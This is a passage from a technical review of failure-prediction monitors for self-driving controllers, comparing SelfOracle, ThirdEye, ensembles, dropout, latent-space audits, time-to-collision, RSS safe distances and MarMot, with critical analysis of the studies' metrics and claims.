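The variational and simple autoencoders performed best. The simple one predicted slightly more failures at the stricter setting, so the variational autoencoder's added complexity brought little benefit. The convolutional autoencoder predicted almost no failures, possibly because it could also reconstruct unfamiliar images. The researchers had suggested accepting a false alarm rate of 0.1% or 0.01%, but they found that the monitor missed nearly every failure at rates below 1%.

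In changed conditions, about two thirds of the alarms were false, even at the stricter setting. Stocco and colleagues expected a higher false alarm rate there than in normal driving, because mild rain or dusk makes the images unfamiliar without causing a crash. At the 5% setting, the variational version was in alarm for roughly 53% of the safe windows if continuing alarms count in full, compared with 77% of the windows before a failure. By that estimate, a failure was only about 1.4 times as likely during an alarm as on average in those drives.

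The measured false alarm rates at the 5% setting were mostly close to 5%. This is also weaker evidence for the gamma curve than it first appears, because the intended rate applies to single frames and the measured rate applies to whole windows of smoothed errors. The LSTM gave almost no false alarms at the 5% setting, so its threshold was probably much too high. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly larger than the variational autoencoder's (0.329 against 0.320), and with a lower threshold it might have predicted far more than 10% of failures.

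DeepRoad also looks for unfamiliar images, but it compares each one directly with stored training images. A network trained to recognise everyday objects extracts features of the image's content and style, which DeepRoad reduces to three numbers. It uses these to measure the distance from the new image to its nearest neighbours among the training images. With both monitors at the 5% setting, SelfOracle's variational version predicted more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad, and their false alarm rates were similar. SelfOracle needed about 3 milliseconds per image, while DeepRoad needed 45.

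DeepRoad's code was not public, so Stocco and colleagues reimplemented it from its description. Memory limits restricted their version to 3,000 stored images, still five times as many as the original used. The gamma threshold also suited it badly, since tightening the setting from 5% to 1% only lowered its false alarm rate in normal driving from 5.4% to 4.0%. A better threshold would probably not have made it match the variational autoencoder, whose area under the precision-recall curve was twice as large.

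### The 1% false alarm rate and the six-second warning

The introduction to the 2019 SelfOracle preprint reports 77% recall with a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving, but the preprint's results do not support that combination. As the table shows, 77% recall came with false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows, and the stricter setting gave 56% recall with false alarms in 0.2%. The introduction may have paired the recall from the looser setting with the accepted false alarm rate from the stricter one. The version published at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2020 drops the 1% claim and keeps the same results. Citations of SelfOracle should use one of the two measured pairs.

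Both versions also state that SelfOracle predicts 77% of failures "up to six seconds in advance". The six seconds come from a separate analysis, in which Stocco and colleagues lengthened the gap between the scored window and the failure. The area under the precision-recall curve declined only slightly, even with a gap of 60 frames (about 6 seconds), although they had expected prediction to become much harder. They did not report recall for that gap in this analysis.

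The researchers warn that this result "must be taken with care", because their tracks contain unusual conditions almost continuously. The simulator varied rain, snow and fog smoothly between their lightest and heaviest levels over 60 seconds. In 6 seconds the weather could move through at most a fifth of its range, so an image from 6 seconds before a crash was nearly as unfamiliar as one from just before it. The test therefore shows that SelfOracle can detect bad weather several seconds before a crash that happens in that weather, but not that it can predict when the crash will come. A simple rain sensor might have done nearly as well on the rainy drives.

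Sudden changes would be a harder test because the monitor has no gradual build-up to detect, for example when a car leaves a tunnel into low sun or a lorry throws spray over its camera. The lead time then depends on how long the controller can keep driving after the image changes, which these experiments did not measure.

### Why an unfamiliar image is not always dangerous

SelfOracle is based on the assumption that a controller is reliable on familiar images and unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) dispute this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, which makes an alarm needless, or it may get a familiar image wrong, an error that a monitor will miss if it checks only for unfamiliarity. They propose judging a monitor by whether it detects inputs outside the "model scope", the set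 of inputs that the network handles correctly. This set differs between networks, even those trained on the same data.

Their evidence comes from image classifiers. They combined three standard image collections with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new kinds of object, altered conditions such as blur, or deliberate attacks on the network. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images using each image's known label. For new kinds of object, where every answer the network gives is wrong by definition, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more with altered conditions and attacks, and it also rejected many correct answers.

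In one of their examples, a classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of the same images after brightening. Suppose a monitor receives equal numbers of both and flags only the brightened images. It detects unfamiliar images perfectly, but it catches only 76% of the classifier's errors, and four out of five of its alarms are for images the classifier got right.

These figures do not transfer directly to cars, because steering has no equivalent of a correct label for each image, but SelfOracle's results suggest the same conclusion. At the 5% setting, the variational autoencoder raised a similar number of alarms for each of the three controllers, although the controllers did not fail equally often.

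| Controller | Scored failures | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 453 | 149 | 33% |
| Epoch | 209 | 489 | 158 | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 490 | 98 | 20% |

Chauffeur coped better with the same weather, so more of the alarms raised while it drove were false. A monitor that checks only the images cannot directly account for this difference. Engineers could raise the threshold for a more capable controller, but they would need recordings of its failures to know by how much.

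The experiment could not measure how often SelfOracle misses failures in familiar conditions, because Stocco and colleagues had trained the controllers until they could complete several laps in normal weather without a failure. The 77% recall therefore applies only to failures in visibly changed conditions. It could be much lower for a controller with a hidden fault driving on a sunny road.

### Newer work on image monitors

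Researchers still use SelfOracle as a baseline. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares its own method with SelfOracle's variational autoencoder for finding risky stretches of simulated road. The autoencoder was trained on only 151 images, so the comparison may understate what SelfOracle can do.

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly answer the second half of the objection in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*. They tested an autoencoder's reconstruction error on a DonkeyCar, a small camera-driven model car, on an indoor track about 20 m long. Two of their four test conditions, darkness and blur, altered the image. The other two left each frame looking normal but disturbed the driving, either by adding noise to the steering and throttle commands or by delaying processing. Reconstruction error distinguished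 images recorded under these driving faults from normal ones about as well as it distinguished blurred images, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.81 for both faults and 0.80 for blur. The area for darkness was 0.90.

Their explanation is that a control fault pushes the car off its usual path until the view becomes unfamiliar. If so, the monitor reacts only after the car has begun to misbehave, which may be early enough for recovery but is too late for prevention. The study does not report how long before the car left the track the error rose. The explanation also needs a more direct test, because off-centre views should not have been very new to the autoencoder. The car was already too far from the centre line in nearly half of the frames recorded in normal conditions.

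Other monitors learn from outcomes, which addresses the first half of the objection. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to predict from camera images whether a vehicle would still be safe a given number of frames later. On a DonkeyCar, where crossing the lane boundary counted as unsafe, a basic version missed 26% of unsafe outcomes 30 frames ahead and 43% at 90 frames. (These misses are called "false positives" in the paper, because "safe" is the positive result.) Accuracy fell clearly as the prediction reached further ahead, unlike in SelfOracle's flat six-second curve.

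A monitor trained on outcomes needs examples of unsafe driving, and it can also encounter unfamiliar images. In a simulated racing game, a network that classified positions as safe or unsafe from images missed 0.4% of unsafe positions in familiar images and 53% in unfamiliar ones. The miss rate on unfamiliar images fell to 7% when the network adjusted itself to each new image until it gave consistent outputs for distorted copies of that image. The same method helped much less in a pole-balancing task, where the miss rate fell only from 22% to 17%.

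The two approaches can also be combined by trusting a danger prediction less when the image is unfamiliar. The 2026 DonkeyCar study includes a network that predicts whether the car will stay close to the centre line. Its ROC area fell from 0.94 in normal conditions to 0.68 in darkness, and it remained overconfident. The researchers therefore divide the log-odds of its prediction by a number T that grows with the reconstruction error. If the network gives a 95% chance of safety and T is 2, the corrected chance is 81%. Combined with averaging predictions over altered copies of the image, this method reduced the average gap between predicted and actual safety to 0.116, from 0.184 with the best existing method. Dividing by T moves every prediction towards 50% but never past it. It would therefore make a car brake more readily in the dark if the car brakes when the predicted chance of safety falls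 below 90%, but would make no difference if the threshold were 50%.

Vision-language models, which can describe an image in words, might separate harmless oddities from dangerous ones. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts such a model with a conventional anomaly detector. The detector marks unusual areas of the road surface but does not identify them, whereas the language model can name a hazard such as a construction zone. The detector had a nearly perfect area under the ROC curve for telling damaged roads from clean ones, but this score was misleading. The two sets of images came from different cameras and places, and the detector had largely learned those differences. It also flagged ordinary lane markings. SelfOracle's test was better in this respect because the weather changed on the same tracks and in the same simulated camera.

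A monitor can also check the image against what the car is doing. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare the action a scene requires with the action the vehicle takes. On 235 computer-generated video clips, it detected 77% of anomalies, against 54% for the comparison method. It also raised more false alarms, 15 against 9 on the 125 normal clips. False alarms on 12% of short normal clips would be far too many on the road, and the test measured whether clips were anomalous, not whether a crash followed. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to robots. Its monitor learns from successful and failed attempts and predicts how the robot's next action will change the risk.

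The controller's planned action may predict its errors better than its internal processing of the image does. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) compared two ways of predicting large errors in the paths planned by the driving network VAD. A monitor that read the network's internal activity had an area under the ROC curve of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, its navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924. These results don't show how well either monitor would predict a crash, since a path can differ from the recorded one and still be safe.

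## Monitors that read the controller's own uncertainty

SelfOracle checks only the camera image, so it raises about as many alarms for a capable controller as for a poor one, and it has little to detect when a faulty network drives on a sunny road. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by taking measurements from the driving network itself. They have mainly measured which parts of the image influence the steering, how much the steering varies when random parts of the network are switched off, and how far separately trained copies of the network disagree.

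### Attention maps turned into a score

An attention map shows how strongly each pixel of the camera image influences the steering command. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used such maps to predict failures. In its example of normal driving, the influential pixels form two clusters along the edges of the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, many of them are in the background.

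If f(x) is the steering angle for an image x, the map is the derivative

h(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x.

A pixel gets a high value if a slight change in its brightness would change the angle a lot. These derivatives fluctuate sharply, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, calculates a map for each copy and averages the maps. This technique is called SmoothGrad. ThirdEye then reduces the map to one number in one of three ways:

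- **Average:** the mean value of all pixels in the map.
- **Change:** the mean difference between this map and the map for the previous frame.
- **Reconstruction error:** how badly an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving rebuilds this map.

The published formula for the change score lets positive and negative differences cancel. If influence moved from the road to the background without changing in total, the score would be zero. But the published scores are all positive, so the software may ignore the sign.

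ThirdEye compares the highest score in each window of about a second with a threshold. As in SelfOracle, the threshold comes from a gamma distribution fitted to scores from normal driving. ThirdEye sets it for a false alarm rate of 5%.

The researchers tested ThirdEye on 71 recorded laps in the Udacity simulator, which contained 349 failures by versions of DAVE-2. The laps fall into three groups:

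- **Extreme weather** (21 laps): rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, with large changes in light.
- **Moderate weather** (30 laps): rain, snow or fog at ten intensities, without the changes in light.
- **Faulty models** (20 laps): sunny weather, but with networks damaged on purpose, for example by wrongly labelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate.

With the change score, ThirdEye predicted 99% of failures on average, with a precision of 44%. SelfOracle predicted 86%, with a precision of 31%. The gap in recall was widest for faulty models, where ThirdEye predicted 100% of failures and SelfOracle 74%. In one case, a car controlled by a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds beforehand, while SelfOracle's rose only once the car had left the road.

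ThirdEye's recall was almost as high 3 seconds before a failure as 1 second before. Stocco and colleagues suggest that a faulty network is highly uncertain all the time, so the warning signs are present well before it fails. If so, the score identifies a bad controller but gives little information about when it will fail. That would make it useful for rejecting the network before a journey, but less useful for deciding when to brake.

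### Dropout and ensembles

Grewal and colleagues tested two methods that compare several predictions for the same image. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, is based on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on while the car drives and processes each image several times, with different neurons off each time.

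The second method, a deep ensemble, trains several networks of the same design on the same data, each starting from different random parameter values. The networks should give similar answers on images like those in the training data, but they may disagree on unfamiliar images, where training did not constrain their answers to match.

In both methods, the uncertainty score is the variance of the N predicted steering angles yᵢ around their mean ȳ:

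s² = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

An invented example with five copies shows how this works.

| Road | Five steering angles | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1°, 2.2° | 2.0° | 0.02 | 0.14° |
| Snow | −4°, 1°, 2°, 4°, 7° | 2.0° | 13.2 | 3.6° |

In the snow, the angles differ from the mean by −6, −1, 0, 2 and 5 degrees. The squares of these differences add up to 66, and dividing by five gives 13.2. The mean command is the same on both roads, so a monitor that checked only the mean would detect nothing unusual.

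Variance cannot reveal an error that all the copies share. If the correct angle is 8° and all five copies give about 2°, the variance is still 0.02. This could happen if they all learned from the same wrong labels, or at a fork where half of the recorded drivers went left and half went right. Training on squared error pulls every copy towards the average of the two directions, so they would all steer at the divider.

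Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the situation. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement between copies of the controller mainly measures this kind, so it should work best in unfamiliar conditions.

### The 2024 comparison

Grewal and colleagues compared both methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on the same three groups of recorded drives. They counted 265 failures, fewer than the original study. They tried dropout rates from 5% to 35% with 2 to 128 passes per image, and ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. The results in the table are averages over the three groups, and the precision and the first recall column are also averaged over the windows 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the failure.

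| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Recall at 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 100% | 97% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 88% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 98% | 95% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 94% | 79% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
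| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 93% | 89% | 82% | about 105 times an ensemble's |

The ensembles had the best balance of precision and recall, but their recall fell at a lead time of 3 seconds, which the researchers treat as sufficient at 30 mph. The ensemble of 50 missed 16% of failures at 3 seconds, compared with almost none at 2 seconds. Dropout predicted nearly as many failures as the ensembles but with far more false alarms, and using more than 32 passes did not help.

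The averages hide large differences between the groups. Each cell in the next table gives precision, then recall.

| Group | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 50 | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 42%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 72%, 95% | 19%, 94% |
| Moderate weather | 96%, 92% | 91%, 90% | 44%, 84% | 12%, 75% |
| Faulty models | 100%, 95% | 98%, 93% | 65%, 57% | 43%, 95% |

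In extreme weather, SelfOracle had a higher F3 score than the ensemble of ten (0.92 against 0.87) because it gave fewer false alarms. SelfOracle did worst on faulty models, as expected. ThirdEye predicted as many of those failures as the ensemble of ten, but more than half of its alarms were false.

The ThirdEye study dismissed uncertainty methods as probably too slow for use on the road, but in this test ThirdEye was slower than the ensembles because it has to calculate derivatives for 20 noisy copies of every image. If the factor of 105 refers to the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye needs about a quarter of a second per image, while DAVE-2 receives a new image every 33 milliseconds. Even the ensemble of 50 finishes within that interval. However, these figures come from a desktop processor and small networks of about 4.7 megabytes each. Fifty copies of a modern planner would need far more memory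 and computation.

### How the scoring changed the ranking

The 2022 and 2024 studies disagree about which of the older monitors is better.

| Monitor | Study | Accepted false alarm rate | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 2022 | 5% | 44% | 99% | 0.85 |
| ThirdEye | 2024 | 5% | 24% | 88% | 0.66 |
| SelfOracle | 2022 | 5% | 31% | 86% | 0.57 |
| SelfOracle | 2024 | 1% | 60% | 79% | 0.75 |

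ThirdEye came out well ahead in 2022 and behind in 2024, although both studies used the same collection of drives. On extreme weather alone, SelfOracle's F3 score rose from 0.33 to 0.92. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changes to the length of the scoring windows. The earlier study used 15 frames for every drive, although the recordings came from different computers and had different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues therefore based each window on the recording's actual frame rate.

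That correction is sensible, but the later study's stricter threshold for SelfOracle may also have contributed. The study reports each monitor's results at the setting that worked best on the test drives, so a difference of a few points between two monitors means little. The ensembles' lead over SelfOracle on faulty models is too large to dismiss for this reason, but its meaning depends on how the researchers obtained it.

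### The ensembles did not drive the cars that failed

The researchers could obtain the original DAVE-2 networks for SelfOracle and ThirdEye, but had to train new ones for dropout and ensembles. They kept only those that could drive several sunny laps without a failure. The new networks then processed the existing recordings. The test set has 380,717 images, and the study computed 15.7 million uncertainty scores. That is about 41 per image, which is consistent with many monitors scoring the same footage.

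The ensembles therefore measured how much healthy networks disagreed about images recorded while another controller was steering. This may not matter much for bad weather, because all of the controllers were trained on sunny images and the same snow would probably be unfamiliar to all of them. However, an ensemble that steered the car might fail in other places, or less often, since averaging several commands can cancel individual errors.

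The problem is more serious for faulty models. The ensemble had no access to the faulty network, so its 95% recall cannot show that a controller's own uncertainty reveals its faults. More likely, the faulty network steered towards the edge of the road, and the healthy copies disagreed about the off-centre view. In that case, the alarm came too late for preventive intervention. An ensemble of copies with the same fault might agree on the wrong steering angle and raise no alarm.

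ThirdEye's 2022 test was better in this respect because it used the faulty networks' own attention maps. Its high recall on those networks is direct evidence that a signal inside a faulty controller differs from the signal inside a healthy one.

A healthy ensemble could still be a useful monitor if an engineer installed it beside a different main controller and used it only to raise alarms. It would then be another image monitor, responding to views in which the correct steering is unclear. That may explain why the ensemble did better than SelfOracle, which responds to any unfamiliar detail in the image.

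### Where the false alarms came from

The 2024 paper contradicts itself about false alarms. It describes them as coming from normal, sunny drives when it explains its measures, but its results section says that precision refers to abnormal conditions. The ThirdEye paper contains the same contradiction.

In moderate weather, the precision of the ensemble of 50 fell from 100% at 2 seconds before the failure to 72% at 3 seconds. If false alarms were counted only on a fixed set of sunny drives, their number should be the same at both times, and precision should have stayed at 100%. The drop therefore suggests that false alarms were also counted on abnormal drives, but it could also occur if the averages count a drive with no correct alarm as having zero precision.

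If false alarms are counted only on sunny drives with a healthy controller, a monitor could reach 100% recall and 100% precision just by detecting snow, because it would be in alarm throughout every snowy drive and never on a sunny one. A score that stayed high for every faulty model would do equally well on the faulty models.

There were also few sunny drives. The researchers set the thresholds using one lap for each of the three groups. If they also measured false alarms on those laps, they tested each threshold on the data used to set it. If each lap lasted three minutes, nine minutes without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about 20 an hour.

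If the false alarms come from abnormal drives instead, the precision figures are more impressive, but the false alarm rate in ordinary driving is almost unmeasured. Either way, the claim in the paper's summary that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms" is too strong, because the ensemble of ten had a precision of 42% in extreme weather.

Neither study used alarms to change how the car drove, and both leave self-healing to future work. Their recall figures therefore count failures that a monitor predicted but did not prevent.

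### An audit of internal signals

A monitor that predicts failures from a network's internal activity may not need that activity, because the car's motion and planned path may carry the same information. The comparison above on VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds, suggested this. Advani's full audit, from September 2026, tested it for several kinds of failure on nuScenes, a collection of recorded real driving.

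The first test applied SelfOracle's idea inside the network by measuring how unusual the internal activity was compared with training. A planned path counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path or included a collision that the human avoided. The measure was hardly better than guessing at predicting these failures, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.500 for features from the front camera and 0.526 for features from the network's top-down view of the scene.

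Monitors trained on examples of good and bad plans did much better. The table compares three versions by area under the ROC curve. The first used VAD's internal planning features, the second used only the car's motion, its navigation command and the planned path, and the third used both.

| What counts as a failure | Internal features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path over 2 m off on average, or a new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
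| Over 1 m off sideways after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction over 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
| Touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding internal features never produced a statistically clear improvement. The last two rows are the fairest test. In the first three, the planned path helps define the failure, so a monitor that receives the path has an obvious advantage. In the last two, coming too close to someone or touching the road boundary also depends on other road users and the map. The second monitor did as well or better on these two rows without receiving that information.

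The high scores for errors in direction are also misleading because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well just by detecting a turn. The navigation command alone, which tells the car to turn or go straight, scored 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor scored close to chance.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of frames are turns, and that errors occur in 40% of turns but only 5% of straight frames. Turns then account for two thirds of the frames with errors, but only about 14% of the correct frames. A monitor that flags every turn has an area under the curve of 0.77, although it cannot distinguish turns with errors from turns without them.

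Advani found this effect only for errors in direction, and it doesn't explain all the high scores in the table. Sideways errors were also harder to predict on bends, where the best area fell to about 0.70. The audit found a similar result for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images. A monitor of its internal features reached 0.780, one that used only the finished map reached 0.825, and a combination of the two reached 0.811.

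The audit weakens the earlier argument that monitors need access to the controller's internal activity. The ThirdEye and ensemble studies compared their methods with each other and with SelfOracle, but not with a simple monitor of recent steering and lane position. Such a monitor might have predicted many of the same failures, particularly with faulty models that drift before they leave the road. If failures were concentrated on bends, a score that rose on every bend would also have looked predictive. A better test would compare bends with bends and snowy stretches with snowy stretches, then check whether adding ensemble variance improves a monitor that already tracks the car's motion.

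The audit tested neither ensembles nor attention maps, so it does not show that they are useless. It used small classifiers, and a larger one might extract more from the same internal features. VAD's planned path also contains far more information than DAVE-2's single steering angle, so a monitor of DAVE-2's output has less to use. None of the "failures" in these recordings was a crash.

Liang and colleagues' work on predicting failures in closed-loop simulation partly supports the audit. On the DriveTransformer network, a monitor that used only internal features about the car's own motion and plan gave as much warning as one that also used features about traffic and the map. Removing the features about the car cut the share of events predicted from 50% to 31%.

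The internal monitor's advantage over output-based methods also shrank when it was compared with a simple classifier trained on the consistency of the car's recent plans. The classifier predicted 53% of events and the internal monitor 50%, with almost the same warning time. The internal monitor still ranked individual frames slightly better. Reading internal activity may therefore add something in some networks, but less than a comparison with weak alternatives suggests. It added under 3% to the running time of the three networks tested.

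### Uncertainty in modern planners

Ensembles have been much worse at predicting collisions in traffic. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five-member ensembles of VAD and UniAD, another end-to-end planner, on nuScenes. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within 1 m of another road user's actual position during the next three seconds, which happened in about 8% of cases. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

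| Risk score | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the planned endpoint across five copies | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Share of copies whose own forecast shows a collision | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Same collision check with a single planner | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Trained monitor, internal features only | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Trained monitor, internal features plus predicted paths | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Endpoint variance was only slightly better than guessing. Dropout reached 0.64 on UniAD and 0.50 in a simulator of dangerous situations. The variance shows how much the plans differ, which doesn't reliably indicate danger. Five copies of a planner may differ on whether to stop 20 m or 30 m ahead on an empty road, which is harmless, or may all produce a path that hits a cyclist. Using each copy's own prediction of whether its plan leads to a collision worked better on both planners, though on VAD it was no better than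 using one copy's prediction.

This result does not directly contradict the 2024 comparison. Lane keeping in a simulated snowstorm tests unfamiliar conditions, while nuScenes resembles these planners' training data. The ensembles were also less diverse, because the copies of UniAD shared one perception system and the copies of VAD differed only in the planning part. The copies therefore could not disagree about whether the cyclist was there. Fully separate copies might do better, but they would require much more computation.

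The best monitor combined internal features with the predicted paths of other road users. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other, but they did not test a trained monitor that used the predicted paths alone, the comparison recommended by the audit of VAD.

In a closed-loop simulator built from real scenes, the car braked to a standstill after the first alarm. UniAD crashed in 63.9% of runs without a monitor, 33.3% with the simple collision check, 26.5% with the monitor of internal features and 23.7% with the combined monitor. When another vehicle approached head-on, the collision check reduced the crash rate only from 85.2% to 81.6%, while the monitor of internal features reduced it to 43.6%. This is the best evidence here that internal features can be useful, although the trained monitor's advantage may come partly from training rather than from the features.

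Every scenario in that simulator was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the monitor would stop the car needlessly. The nuScenes recordings suggest that needless stops would be frequent. At one false alarm every two minutes, the combined monitor detected only 34% to 54% of collision episodes across four planners. Detecting 71% to 84% meant accepting a false alarm every 30 seconds.

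### Vision-language models

Some newer controllers are built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. Much of the work on these models' internal uncertainty concerns robots. *SAFE* (2025) took methods for detecting false statements by language models and applied them to vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. Some of these methods use the probability of each piece of output, and others compare several outputs for the same input. A classifier trained on the models' internal features gave promising results on robot tasks.

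*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) assumes that internal features carry signs of a coming failure that neither the images nor the robot's actions reveal. This assumption failed for VAD. It may hold for robots that handle objects, but showing this would require adding the internal features to a good monitor of the robot's actions.

A driving model that produces text could also include its confidence in its output, but this may be the least reliable uncertainty signal. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty (2026) gave vision-language models driving questions without an image. Some were inconsistent in refusing to answer, and others gave confident recommendations anyway. Some models also failed to change their answers when the weather in an image was altered. A monitor that relied on such a model's stated confidence might raise no alarm even if the camera were covered.

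## Monitors that predict collisions from the whole driving system

A car can hit another vehicle even when its camera image looks familiar and its driving network's outputs are consistent. Predicting such a collision requires information about where other road users are going and what the car is about to do. The oldest methods use a fixed formula to calculate the danger from distances and speeds. Newer monitors learn to estimate it from the data that pass between the modules of a driving system.

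### Time to collision

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed grading near misses by the time left until the two vehicles would collide. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, define this time to collision (TTC) as the time until impact if both road users keep to their present course. For one car following another, *PAVE* (2025) gives the formula

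TTC = d / (v_r − v_f) if v_r > v_f, and infinity otherwise.

Here d is the gap, v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. A car at 30 m/s (67 mph) that is 40 m behind one at 20 m/s has a TTC of 4 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the TTC is infinite even with a gap of 5 m, so it gives no warning of tailgating until the front car brakes.

TTC also leaves out how hard it would be to avoid the crash. An early Swedish method for urban intersections classed a conflict as serious if the TTC was below 1.5 seconds when a road user began to evade. Researchers who extended it to rural intersections found that they had to consider speed as well. If the front vehicle keeps its speed, the rear car needs a constant deceleration of

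a = (v_r − v_f) / (2 × TTC).

At a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds, a closing speed of 5 m/s requires gentle braking at 1.7 m/s², but 20 m/s requires 6.7 m/s², which is close to the limit for hard braking.

Such formulas can work very well in simple situations. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) used simulation to test a monitor based on braking measures. When a vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, all during slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. Only 18 of the simulated cases needed no braking, too few to measure false alarms well, and the monitor braked in four of them. When traffic crossed the car's path, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 cases (1.1%).

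### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does cover tailgating. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into mathematical conditions. The condition for following another car rests on a worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

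d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_r or more, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_r and 8 m/s² for b_f. With both cars at 30 m/s, the calculation is as follows.

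| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during its response time | 30 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² | 9.1 m |
| Rear car while braking | 30.6² / 8 | 117.0 m |
| Front car while braking | 30² / 16 | 56.3 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 9.1 + 117.0 − 56.3 | about 70 m |

A gap of 40 m therefore breaks the rule, although the TTC is infinite.

To prove that this distance is sufficient, it is enough to check two moments, because in the worst case the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f or if the rear car misjudges the gap. Assuming a higher b_f would be safer but would require a larger gap. In the extreme case, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary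 and keep a gap of 126 m, which would make normal traffic impossible.

A car can break the RSS rule without being about to crash. In the example, a rear car that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² needs a gap of only about 11 m, and most front cars never brake that hard. If researchers score RSS as a collision predictor, many of its alarms will count as false even though the rule is working as intended. Engineers can also use the rule to override a controller's commands, which doesn't require predicting collisions.

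### MarMot and the mirrored image

TTC and the RSS distance are the same for a good and a bad controller in the same position. MarMot instead tests the controller itself. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, borrowed the idea from metamorphic testing, a way of testing software when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If a camera image shows a bend to the right, its mirror image shows the same bend to the left, and the steering angle should be equal and opposite. The score is

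u = | −s − s′ |,

where s is the steering angle for the original image and s′ is the angle for the mirrored one. If the network steers 5° right for the original but only 2° left for the mirror image, the score is 3°.

Four other versions of MarMot darken the image, raise its contrast, add noise or blur it, none of which should change the steering much. MarMot smooths the scores over ten frames and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the highest value from seven normal laps by more than 10%. It needs no access to the network's internals and runs the controller only once more per image.

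Ayerdi and colleagues tested it on a small rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor tracks at up to 0.4 m/s. They made the rover fail by digitally altering its images, changing its surroundings (for example, covering the tape) and using faulty networks. The table gives the share of failed drives in which each monitor raised an alarm, first on track 1, then on track 2.

| Monitor | Altered images | Changed surroundings | Faulty networks |
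|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 17%, 27% | 18%, 11% | 12%, 9% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% |

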